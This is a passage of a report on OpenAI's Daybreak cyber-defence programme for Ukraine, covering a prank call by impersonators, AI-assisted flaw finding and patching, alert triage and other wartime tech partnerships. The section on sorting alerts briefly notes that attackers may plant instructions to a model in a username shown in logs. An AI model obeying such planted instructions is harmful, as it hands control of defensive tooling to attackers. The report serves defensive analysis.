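"Ukrainian teams" could mean a few analysts at CERT-UA or hundreds of engineers across the country. Every site on Ukraine's critical infrastructure register is unlikely to get its own workspace in the first months, because that would more than triple the worldwide programme from its early-September size. It is much more likely that a few central teams will use Daybreak on behalf of others, or that OpenAI will begin with the largest operators.

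The only clue to how long the free access will last is OpenAI's target of using up the $1 billion in subsidised access within six months, by about the beginning of March 2027. If that money pays for Ukraine's access, the free period could end then, unless OpenAI extends it. Ukraine would want to know the end date before rebuilding any of its daily procedures around the tool.

The rules on data matter most for security. Unless Ukraine has negotiated stricter terms than Daybreak's usual ones, OpenAI could end up storing descriptions of unrepaired flaws in many Ukrainian systems, which would be valuable to Russian intelligence. The ministry could reduce the risk by limiting what staff may upload or by insisting that OpenAI delete their requests promptly.

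### The call from "Umerov"

More information about OpenAI's plans for Ukraine came from a prank call. On 11 November 2026, Biddle (2026) reported in The Intercept article *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* that a Russian comedy duo had tricked three OpenAI officials into a 17-minute video call. The officials, who thought they were speaking to the senior Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov, were Baker; Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives; and Ben Crampton, who handles national security matters in Europe. The pranksters later posted a recording on the video site Rumble.

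The duo, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, call themselves Vovan and Lexus. They have made prank calls to famous people since 2011, including Elton John and the American senator John McCain. Biddle notes that their pranks have often matched Russian foreign policy priorities. Critics accuse them of working with the Russian government, which they deny. In *Russia calling*, an AFP report in the South China Morning Post, cybersecurity researchers say the two have increasingly targeted Western officials who criticise Moscow. The researchers describe live video calls in which a prankster posed as a former American ambassador to Russia. A picture with the article shows Stolyarov made up as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

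The prankster Vovan told The Intercept that the meeting with OpenAI had been easy to arrange (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials*). He and Lexus contacted a senior Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, whom Wilkins does not name, and the official offered to set it up. *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI*, published by the Russian state outlet Вести.ru, adds that the arrangements took several weeks. Both details come from the pranksters, who have an interest in making the Ukrainian side look careless. The Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately answer The Intercept's request for comment.

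Accounts differ on which office the caller posing as Umerov claimed to hold. Biddle calls Umerov the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to the Russian site Life.ru, in *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026), the OpenAI officials believed they were talking to the secretary of the National Security and Defense Council. Either post would give a caller a believable reason to ask about cyber tools.

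Much of the conversation concerned military help. When the caller asked about AI services for offensive use, Crampton replied that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine", but might not achieve that straight away. He said that many of the company's leaders would not want its technology used in offensive military operations, and that his team's task was to explain that the line between offence and defence is "quite conditional" in some situations.

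Crampton also said that OpenAI had a contact in Ukraine's defence ministry, mainly through a colleague in Washington who had worked with the team behind Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield information system. Wilkins reports that the officials mentioned continuing talks with the US Department of Defense about supplying Ukraine with AI tools. OpenAI's September announcement had presented its help as civilian, so these remarks suggest that some of its staff hoped to help the military too, though they do not show that the company had decided to do so.

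*Российские пранкеры обманули топ-менеджеров OpenAI, обсудив военную помощь Украине*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the two sides also discussed joint work with the Ukrainian government on the call, including using Daybreak Blue to find vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the BBC's report about GPT-5.6 Sol and is the best public hint that Ukrainian teams had started using Daybreak or were about to. However, a discussion of use is weaker evidence than a statement from a user.

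The claim about the next step comes only from Life.ru, a Russian outlet that receives funding from Russia's own digital ministry. It reported the pranksters as saying that OpenAI planned to give Ukraine access to a more advanced model. Its headline refers to a move from defence to "hacking tests", which sounds like Daybreak Red, the tier that covers penetration tests. That step would be unremarkable, though Life.ru presented it as a revelation. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue and offers Red to organisations with more demanding work.

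OpenAI did not dispute that the call took place. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company had begun investigating weeks earlier and had worked with "the relevant authorities" before concluding that the call was a prank. He said the company had since acted to prevent similar incidents, but did not explain how. His statement confirms the call but not every word of the recording, which the pranksters controlled and could have edited. The officials may also have made their plans sound firmer than they were, because they were speaking privately to someone they wanted to please.

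### A meeting is not an account

If the pranksters' story is true, the deception worked because they approached the Ukrainian side first. OpenAI would then have received the request from a real official, perhaps one its staff already knew. Each side could assume that the other had checked who was calling. Calling Umerov's office on a number found independently, or asking the ministry to confirm the meeting, would have been a simple precaution.

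People who know an official can still be fooled by an impersonator. In May 2026 the same duo posed as Umerov in a telephone call to Deividas Matulionis, a senior adviser to the Lithuanian president who knows Umerov. According to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*, they used an AI copy of his voice, and Matulionis believed the call was genuine for nearly three months. But the site dates the call to May and the pranksters' release of the recording to 1 July, which allows two months at most. By then anyone dealing with Ukrainian officials could have learned that the duo was impersonating Umerov. The OpenAI call probably came later, since the company said on 11 November that it had begun investigating "weeks" before.

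War makes such checks harder. Ukrainian officials change posts at short notice, and the digital ministry alone had two ministers and an acting minister in 2026. Senior officials hold sensitive meetings by video and may ask the other side to keep them quiet, which discourages staff from checking with colleagues. It is also awkward to demand proof of identity from a high official of a country under attack. A fixed rule that every such call must be confirmed through a second channel would spare staff that awkwardness, because nobody could take the request personally.

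Wilkins asks what would stop more malicious people from getting a meeting in the same way. Probably not much would have stopped them, at least before OpenAI changed its procedures. But a meeting does not give anyone access to a model, and nothing public suggests that the pranksters obtained an account or any confidential code. To get into Daybreak, the false Umerov would have needed an organisation that could pass OpenAI's review, as well as accounts for its staff. Ordinary ChatGPT is much easier to get into, and Life.ru's editors used it to make a picture for their article about the prank.

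The callers still learned that OpenAI had a link to the defence ministry and roughly who provided it, and they heard about talks with the Pentagon. A hacking group could use this to write a convincing email to the colleague in Washington, or to a Ukrainian official waiting for news from OpenAI. Attackers in Ukraine already imitate CERT-UA to get people to install harmful software, and a fake invitation to join Daybreak would be an obvious next step.

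The call also points to a possible weakness in the agreement. OpenAI can check a company's registration papers or an employee's passport, but it cannot easily tell whether a particular Ukrainian organisation needs Daybreak, so it may rely on the government's word. An impostor claiming to speak for the government might then recommend a front company as a legitimate defender. OpenAI could prevent this by accepting recommendations only from a few people at the ministry whom it has verified in advance, and by confirming each recommendation with a second person there.

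## Finding and fixing flaws with AI

After an AI model flags a possible flaw, a Ukrainian team with a Daybreak account still has to confirm it, judge its urgency, write and test a patch, install it and check that it worked. AI models have made the early steps much faster, but the later ones depend on staff, spare equipment and permission to interrupt a service, so a backlog tends to form there.

OpenAI calls its version of this work the Defense Factory. AI agents continuously look for flaws, test them and prepare fixes for people to review. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the system grew out of an internal security drive that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas.

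### The nine steps

The table follows the example of the hospital booking site that lets patients see strangers' appointments.

| Step | What the model does | What a person decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the systems | Matches records of servers, software and owners | Which systems the team may test | A forgotten server stays off the list |
| Review the code | Reads the booking program and its settings | Where to look first | The team has only part of the code |
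| Propose a vulnerability | Suggests that the site does not check who is asking | Whether the idea is worth testing | The model invents a flaw or overlooks a real one |
| Confirm it | Tries other booking numbers on a test copy | Whether the result is a security problem | The copy differs from the real site |
| Rank it | Suggests a severity and looks for duplicates | How much harm patients could suffer | A serious flaw waits behind trivial ones |
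| Write a patch | Adds the missing check | Who should be able to see a booking | Receptionists lose access too |
| Test the patch | Repeats the attack and makes normal bookings | Whether the tests cover enough | The patch blocks one route and leaves another open |
| Install it | Prepares the update and a way to undo it | When the hospital can risk an interruption | The site does not restart |
| Check the result | Repeats the test on the live site | Whether to close the case | Staff updated one server and missed another |

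### Finding a flaw and proving it

In *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, reports finding six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers first built an isolated laboratory with MikroTik machines, gathered documentation and wrote rules for safe testing. An AI agent then created and restored test machines, compared software versions, analysed compiled code and wrote scripts to check suspected flaws. One particularly effective method was to skip, repeat or reorder the fixed stages of a login. One of the flaws was of this kind, in a service for measuring connection speed that let strangers reach a state that should have required a login.

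Another flaw affected SSH, a common way to control a machine remotely. An SSH user can log in with a pair of digital keys, one public and one private. The router should compare the whole public key with its stored copy, but RouterOS compared only part of it. An attacker who knew that part and the username could make a different key and log in without the user's private key.

CERT Polska confirmed every suspicion on a real RouterOS system, ran control tests and repeated the attack on a clean machine. Its researchers then judged how much harm each flaw could do. They found it most laborious to prepare the laboratory and background material, choose what to investigate, and verify the results. The models sped up the analysis but did not replace that work.

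OpenAI had similar difficulties and reproduced 19.5% of its findings by running the affected software. The rest were not necessarily false, because a test can also fail when the test copy lacks a component that the real system has. OpenAI had to fix such problems before it could distinguish false findings from faulty tests. After this check, it puts the rate of false findings at 0.81%.

Teams that skip the check leave the work to somebody else. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) showed an AI-written report describing a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. He stopped paying rewards for reports in February. Since then the reports have become much better, but they still arrive in large numbers, and many describe ordinary bugs that don't affect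 security. He says each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

### Ranking, patching and checking

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and knew of real attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, though some attacks go unnoticed. The EU agency ENISA (2026) has recommended moving resources from finding flaws to ranking and repairing them.

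A model can help rank flaws, but people need to check its judgement. At first, OpenAI's agents gave severity labels that were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions. Staff wrote down the priorities they expected, with reasons, and tested the agents against them. The agents also identified 37% of findings as duplicates. If these weren't removed, two engineers might each spend a day on the same flaw.

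The flaw must then go to someone who can fix it. In a large organisation, the security team that finds a flaw often can't change the affected program and may not know who can. OpenAI gave its agents records of which team ran which service so that they could assign flaws to the right team, and the teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the assignments. A Ukrainian ministry might have more trouble finding someone to fix a flaw if the contractor that wrote the system has closed or its engineers have joined the army.

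Codex wrote all the patches in OpenAI's security drive, and engineers later withdrew 0.53% of them. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was working on its own code, with its own engineers available to answer questions. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, warns in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that models can propose patches that create new problems. A hospital that buys its booking software usually can't patch it, so it has to report the flaw to the maker and wait for a fix.

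OpenAI also found that the patches its engineers had accepted did not always match those running on its servers. Its *Defense Factory playbook* therefore recommends testing the installed fix independently before closing a case.

A successful patch won't remove an intruder who got in earlier. CERT Polska told MikroTik's customers to look for unfamiliar users and scripts after updating, because attackers had been creating a powerful account called "ops" that the update might not remove.

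### Sorting alerts

Log triage is a different task, and a model's usefulness for it depends heavily on how often it raises a false alarm.

Suppose a monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other alerts. It finds 19 attacks and misses one, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,980 harmless alerts. Analysts therefore receive roughly 219 flagged alerts, of which fewer than one in ten is real. At ten minutes each, checking them takes more than 36 hours.

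If a better filter wrongly flags only 0.2% of the harmless alerts, it still finds 19 attacks, but with about 20 false alarms. About half of the flagged alerts are now real attacks, and the analysts finish in six and a half hours. They still miss one attack, and if it hit the register of land ownership, the harm would outweigh the time saved.

The result also depends on where the team uses the filter. The State Service's monitoring centre recorded about 9,500 alerts and 248 incidents in half a year. If each incident came from a single alert, the weaker filter would flag about 236 real alerts and 185 false ones, which analysts could easily handle. But even the better filter would produce around 283,000 false alarms if it were applied to the 141.5 million security events behind those alerts.

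A team must also decide what the model may do without human approval. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but cutting a substation's link to its control room could be dangerous. Attackers may also try to influence what the model does, for example by putting instructions to it in a username that will appear in the log.

### Why repair falls behind

Another invented team confirms 60 flaws a week but can install only 15 patches, so its backlog grows by 45 a week and reaches 585 after 13 weeks. The other rows show what happens if the team doubles one of the two rates.

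| Weekly rates | Flaws confirmed in 13 weeks | Patches installed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 confirmed, 15 installed | 780 | 195 | 585 |
| 120 confirmed, 15 installed | 1,560 | 195 | 1,365 |
| 60 confirmed, 30 installed | 780 | 390 | 390 |

If a model doubles the rate at which flaws are found and the team still patches only 195, the backlog more than doubles. The model could still help if it found flaws more dangerous than those the team already knew about. If attackers exploited the original 780 flaws as rarely as they exploit publicly disclosed ones, they would use about 11. The team's 195 patches would be more than enough to fix those 11 if it could identify them.

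Organisations are often slow to patch flaws. CERT-EU puts the typical patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. The people who maintain shared software are under pressure too. OpenUK notes that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, made more than 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories between March and May 2026 and still received more requests than it could review. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that poor AI reports affect large projects most, and that these projects' maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

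Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. They are also increasingly using flaws before a patch exists. CERT-EU cites an estimate by Google that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. In 2018 it began 63 days after disclosure.

The RouterOS attacks followed this pattern. eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* dates the first known successful attacks to 2 September at the latest, a day before MikroTik released its patches. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* reports that internet scans on 5 September found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that accepted SSH connections, though the scans did not check how many were vulnerable. Installing the patches faster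 would have protected many owners from later attacks, but only earlier discovery of the flaws could have prevented the first ones. So finding flaws remains valuable even for a team with a long backlog, especially in equipment that thousands of organisations use.

CERT-EU expects the surge in newly found flaws to ease eventually. It argues that AI is uncovering flaws that software makers neglected for decades, and that each flaw fixed is gone for good. This is plausible for old, stable programs but less certain for software that changes every week, since new code brings new flaws.

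### Power and water systems

A power company can't restart a controller that operates circuit breakers as casually as an office restarts its computers overnight, and a water company needs its pumps and chemical dosing to keep working. Such equipment may run for years between planned stops. Some of it is so old that the maker no longer supplies updates. For newer equipment, the operator may have to wait until the maker approves an update for that exact installation.

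Testing is also difficult. A model can check a booking site on a copy that costs almost nothing, but a realistic copy of a pumping station needs the same controllers, sensors and valves, and a small utility probably has no spare set. Its equipment may also be spread over dozens of sites, some of which an engineer has to visit.

The war makes it harder for Ukraine's power operators to update their software. An operator that has lost generating units or transformers to missile strikes has less spare capacity to use while it updates the remaining equipment, and engineers repairing bomb damage have less time for software.

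Operators can reduce the risk before they can install an update. For routers that owners could not update immediately, CERT Polska recommended switching off the exposed services or accepting connections only from trusted management networks. A water company could often do that without stopping its pumps. CERT-EU also suggests dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and using AI to write rules that detect attempts to exploit a known flaw. These measures leave the flaw in place, and an attacker who gets onto the trusted network can still exploit it.

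### When patches cause outages

In November 2026 a run of failures in the United States showed what can happen when organisations change important systems in a hurry. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported the causes given at the time:

- Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade, and traced the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI agents were not the cause.
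- The Federal Aviation Administration had a network malfunction, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments.
- Apple said an internal update had disrupted its services.
- The National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called routine maintenance.

The last case has the clearest link to security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including at the agency, had failed to come back up after patching prompted by an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find the flaws.

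The evidence is weaker for the other outages. An update can fail for reasons unrelated to security, and Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. The government found no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Experts quoted by The Straits Times still thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov, said that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours, without full testing. The number of patches has grown. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

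A careful operator would first install an urgent patch on one less important machine, watch it, and keep a tested way to return to the old version. The other machines remain vulnerable during this test, and it won't catch every problem, as Microsoft's months-old defect shows. A Ukrainian power company therefore has to compare the chance of an attack in the next few days with the chance that the patch itself will cause an outage. An AI model can estimate the chance of an attack from known attacks, but the company's engineers will usually know more about the risk from the patch.

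### Evidence from public agencies

The best evidence on OpenAI's models comes from European agencies that used them on other organisations' software, because the maintainers could confirm or reject the results. ENISA found four flaws in the EU institutions' shared software, all since fixed. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) also reports a larger review, in which ENISA and CERT-EU examined 27 software projects with several companies' frontier models and other tools. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

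That is a very high rate, in contrast to the invented reports that Stenberg used to receive. But it covers only the findings that maintainers had assessed, and the agencies may have discarded many weaker ones first. The agencies used several models, so the rate doesn't show how well OpenAI's did. It also doesn't show how many of the 84 confirmed flaws have patches, or how many organisations have installed them.

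CERT Polska's work went further towards fixing flaws. MikroTik patched them, and the Polish team confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen. Ukrainian teams may not be able to repeat this work in the same way, because the Polish team used a specialised cyber model as well as Sol and had access through a separate OpenAI programme for government agencies.

CERT-EU has also built its own system from publicly available models. Different agents handle different kinds of vulnerability and share what they learn. For each confirmed flaw, the system writes a patch and can submit it to the project's developers. CERT-EU says the system consistently finds real, exploitable flaws, but doesn't say how many it has found or how many patches developers have accepted.

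### Independent tests and company accounts

Independent tests provide more evidence about finding and exploiting flaws than about fixing them. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated security systems. CERT-EU reports that the seven teams found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also disclosed 18 real vulnerabilities to the software's developers.

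Models have improved much since then. On CVE-Bench, a set of tests built from real critical vulnerabilities, the best AI agents at first completed 13% of attacks. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company ran that test itself. *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (Euronews, December 2026) reported a further advance. These results leave little doubt that current models can find serious weaknesses, but they don't show whether a model can repair a program without breaking it.

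Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. This is consistent with patching being the harder task, since a patch has to stop every version of an attack without disrupting normal use, while an attack has to work only once.

Companies report more about repair, but they choose what to publish:

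- OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of its security drive. It has not said how many flaws it found in total or how many remain open.
- The financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, according to OpenAI's playbook, with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them.
- GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, as described in Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.
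- In an earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the company said its tool had led to 14 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The catalogue entries are the easiest for outsiders to check. The first two examples come from technology companies with modern software and many engineers, so they probably show the best that a well-equipped team can achieve.

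OpenAI's help for American water systems would be a closer comparison for Ukraine, but the company does not say how many utilities, flaws or installed patches were involved, or whether the work covered pump controllers or ordinary office systems. The example therefore shows that such help is possible, but not how much difference it made.

### Results from Ukraine and how to measure them

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the ministry had published a result from Ukraine. Zorz wrote on 17 November that the ministry "uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure", a firmer claim than OpenAI's promise of access in September, but he named no Ukrainian organisation, flaw or patch. His article did give results for ENISA and Poland. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account of its work with allied agencies, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which reports that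 NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this figure measures how much NATO used the models, not what it gained.

The most useful single measure would be the time from discovering a flaw to installing a working patch on every affected machine. The ministry would need to count unfixed flaws as well as fixed ones. Otherwise a team could report an average of three days by fixing the easy flaws and leaving the hard ones untouched for a year.

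By late July 2026, organisations had fixed about a quarter of the problems found in the State Cyber Protection Centre's checks, which gives Ukraine a rough baseline. If the centre scanned the same organisations again in 2027, it could report how many old problems remained and how quickly the organisations had dealt with new ones. Comparing organisations that used Daybreak with similar ones that did not would help separate the tool's effect from that of new staff or new legal orders.

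OpenAI's playbook suggests further measures, including how many systems the agents can test, how many findings prove correct and how much human effort the work takes. For Ukraine, it would be especially important to count the patches that staff had to withdraw and any hours of service lost because of them. Analysts sorting alerts would need to record missed attacks and false alarms separately, since a filter can reduce one by increasing the other.

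The ministry could publish these as national totals after a delay of some months, without naming the organisations or describing the flaws. Russian hackers would learn little from a statement that, for example, power companies now install urgent patches in 12 days instead of 40, but Ukrainians and the donors who pay for their cyber defence would have a much better idea of whether Daybreak was helping.

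## Ukraine's other wartime technology partnerships

When OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine, Western technology companies had already been helping the country for more than four and a half years. Some donated products they normally sell, others sold theirs to foreign donors, and a few built new services with Ukrainian officials. These older arrangements show what terms Ukraine usually gets, and some have run long enough for researchers to study whether they worked.

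### Four kinds of partnership

In a donated service, a company lets Ukraine use its product free of charge but still owns and runs it. In a purchase, the supplier is paid under a contract, often by a foreign government in Ukraine's case. In joint development, the two sides build something neither had before, such as an AI assistant for a government portal. In data sharing, one side gives the other information to learn from, such as traces of a cyberattack or video from the front.

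Many partnerships fit more than one category. A company that donates security software may also learn about the newest Russian malware, because such software often sends its findings back to the company. A donation can also become a purchase when the free period ends. Daybreak is a donated service for now, since Ukraine reportedly pays nothing for it.

### Microsoft's warnings and free cloud services

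Several hours before Russia's full-scale invasion began on 24 February 2022, Microsoft's analysts detected a new wave of destructive attacks on Ukrainian networks. According to Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*, they immediately told the Ukrainian government about the malware, which they named FoxBlade, and advised it on how to stop the attacks. Within three hours, the company had written signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise specific malware, and added them to its Defender service. Ukrainian offices with an up-to-date copy of Defender could then detect FoxBlade even if nobody there had heard of it.

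Microsoft also let Ukrainian institutions run their systems in its data centres across Europe. In November 2022, Microsoft's *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine* (2022) announced that this would be free throughout 2023. The company valued its help for 2023 at about $100 million and its total support since the invasion at more than $400 million. It has since extended the free services to the end of 2027 for government institutions, schools and universities, and regional authorities (Microsoft, 2026). By June 2026 it put its total support at more than $700 million.

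If the earlier total covered everything up to the end of 2023, Microsoft gave roughly $300 million in help over the following two and a half years, or about $120 million a year, down from more than $200 million a year. The drop is larger if the newer figure already includes the help promised for 2027. Microsoft sets these values itself, so, as with OpenAI's credits, the totals are not directly comparable with cash.

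During the Russian occupation of Kherson, Kherson National Technical University worked with Microsoft and Ukrainian partners to move more than 20 terabytes of student records, research and core systems to the cloud. The university continued teaching online after Russian forces seized its campus.

Most of the named recipients are civilian, but the help has never been limited to civilian uses. In the first week of the invasion, Microsoft warned Ukraine about attacks on military institutions and manufacturers as well as on banks and emergency services. In June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, thanked the company for cloud infrastructure that supported "essential government and security operations".

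### Amazon and the state's records

Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law about a week before Russia invaded. On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who ran government work at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), met Ukraine's ambassador in London over lunch. They wrote a list by hand of the most essential data, including the population register, property and tax records, and anti-corruption databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022).

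AWS then sent three of its Snowballs, which are rugged storage devices, from Dublin. According to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*, they reached Kraków on the Saturday morning and Ukraine that night. Staff can copy records onto such a device and carry it out of danger, which avoids the delay of sending large amounts of data over the internet. At one gigabit per second, a fast office connection, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about three months to send.

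The project grew quickly. Amazon counted more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. Nextgov's *How a push to the cloud helped a Ukrainian bank* (2023) reported that by November 2023, Maxwell was citing 161 state registries, 356 organisations and 15 petabytes moved to the cloud. By then, AWS had committed more than $105 million in support.

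PrivatBank, which serves about 40% of Ukraine's population, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of client data off 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. Its head of IT said he saw no reason to move back after the war.

Fedorov defended the move by saying "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud", according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). The article also described a memorandum on Amazon's continuing support, signed in Las Vegas that November. Fedorov's argument still applies, as Russia struck Ukrainian data centres more than 30 times in two months, deputy digital minister Vitalii Balashov said in autumn 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. A copy abroad is less useful against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, because the password may also give access to the copy.

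In a survey between August and October 2025, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) found that Ukrainian organisations still relied heavily on American suppliers, including AWS (*Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution*, 2026).

### Google, Mandiant and Cloudflare

A distributed denial-of-service attack tries to knock a website offline by using thousands of hijacked computers to send it more requests than it can answer. A protection service places its own large network between the website and the internet to absorb the attack traffic and let ordinary visitors through.

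Google already had such a service, Project Shield. Soon after the invasion, it offered it free to Ukrainian government websites and to embassies around the world, according to Google's *An update on the threat landscape*. Google's *Fog of war* reports that the company also donated 50,000 licences for Workspace, its package of email and office programs.

Mandiant, a security company that Google bought in 2022, supplied Ukraine with people as well as software. It worked through the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a group in which Western companies coordinate their help to Ukraine. Google's report *Fog of War* lists "compromise assessments", or searches for intruders who may already be inside a network, among the services. Mandiant's responders also helped government bodies and infrastructure operators deal with ongoing attacks.

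Cloudflare, another American company, gave Ukrainian organisations similar protection against floods of malicious traffic. By December 2022 it covered about 130 web domains belonging to more than 50 government agencies and companies, according to *The latest on attacks, traffic patterns and cyber protection in Ukraine* (Starzak, 2022). Several times that September and October, attacks made up more than 80% of traffic to sites with Ukrainian addresses. Cloudflare also protected 79 Ukrainian charities and other non-profits for free, 54 of which had joined since the invasion. It set its machines in the region to disable themselves if they lost power or connection, in case Russian troops captured them.

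Once a ministry has routed its website through Cloudflare or Project Shield, the service filters traffic without a Ukrainian analyst having to act on each attack. This filtering does not protect against an employee opening an infected attachment.

### The Tallinn Mechanism

Donor governments coordinate most of their civilian cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism, which they set up in December 2023. The aid includes hardware, software, incident response and training, and the mechanism has also supported satellite terminals, according to the UK government. The donors therefore often pay companies for the kinds of services that Google or Microsoft gave away.

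Ukrainian bodies propose the projects, and an interdepartmental working group that includes the National Coordination Centre for Cybersecurity reviews them before the government presents them to donors. A project office in Kyiv has coordinated the work since April 2025. Estonia's development agency, ESTDEV, reports that it funded the office, which works with the State Service, the foreign ministry and the SBU.

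By the end of October 2025, support from the Tallinn Mechanism's partners had reached €241.7 million, including €60.9 million announced that year, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025). The statement lists the United States as one of 13 members, but not as one of the governments that endorsed the text.

A year later the partners met in Rome. They had allocated just over €32.4 million so far in 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council. That was a little more than half the amount announced by the same point in 2025. Spain became the 15th member and Japan became an observer. Eight other countries attended for the first time and were considering joining. Having more members does not necessarily increase funding by much. Italy, for example, doubled its contribution when it took over the chair in July 2026, but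 only from €1 million to €2 million.

Projects take time to approve and deliver. In the project office's first year, Ukraine finished seven projects worth more than 300 million hryvnias, or roughly €6 million. More than 20 others were under way, and about 70 were waiting for donors to approve them, InternetUA reported in July. By the Rome meeting, Ukraine had finished more than ten projects, and about 30 were in progress. These figures exclude help that donors deliver in other ways, such as Estonia's five cyber exercises since December 2024, which trained more than 570 Ukrainian specialists.

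At the Rome meeting, Serhii Prokopenko, a security council official, proposed a special fund that could pay for urgent needs quickly. A power company whose network has just failed, for example, cannot wait in a queue of 70 projects. The donors responded favourably but had not yet put money into the fund.

In June 2026, the EU added Ukraine to its Cybersecurity Reserve, giving it another source of help with very large incidents (Poireault, 2026, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*). Under the scheme, which ENISA manages, the EU signs contracts with trusted private response teams in advance. A country can call on them when its own teams are overwhelmed.

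Military aid goes through a separate group, the IT Coalition, led by Estonia and Luxembourg. Its members contributed more than €1 billion in two years, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *IT Coalition led by Estonia and Luxembourg* (2025). That is about four times the civilian total, but it covers the armed forces' communications and computing in general, not just cyber defence.

### AI companies

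In September 2025 the ministry launched Diia.AI, an assistant on the Diia public services portal that runs on Google's Gemini models. Citizens can ask it in everyday Ukrainian how to obtain a document. The first document it could issue itself was a certificate of income. The work is joint development, in which Google supplies the model and the ministry connects it to state services.

In the same year, the ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar began developing a national language model intended to handle Ukrainian better than foreign models do. They chose Google's Gemma as its base. Gemma's weights are public, so Ukrainian engineers can train and run a copy on their own machines, whereas Daybreak users send their requests to OpenAI.

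Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from many sources, works much closer to the fighting. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv in June 2022, and the ministry signed a cooperation agreement with the company in 2023. In May 2026 Fedorov, as defence minister, said the results included a system for analysing air attacks in detail and tools for handling large volumes of intelligence. The armed forces also use Palantir's technology to plan long-range strikes inside Russia, according to Зеркало.az's *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит Украине ИИ-систему для киберзащиты* (2026).

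Ukraine has also given AI developers access to battlefield data in return. In January 2026, Brave1 opened a "Dataroom", built with Palantir, where approved developers can train models on this data, starting with images of attack drones. This is the clearest case of data sharing among these partnerships. Few other countries have so many recent recordings of drones in combat.

Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, offered the Ukrainian defence ministry free access in March 2022. A user uploads a photograph, and the system looks for the same face among billions of pictures the company has gathered from websites, including the Russian social network VKontakte. Ukrainian officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers and find their relatives. A wrong match could lead officials to tell a family that a living son was dead, or to arrest the wrong person at a checkpoint.

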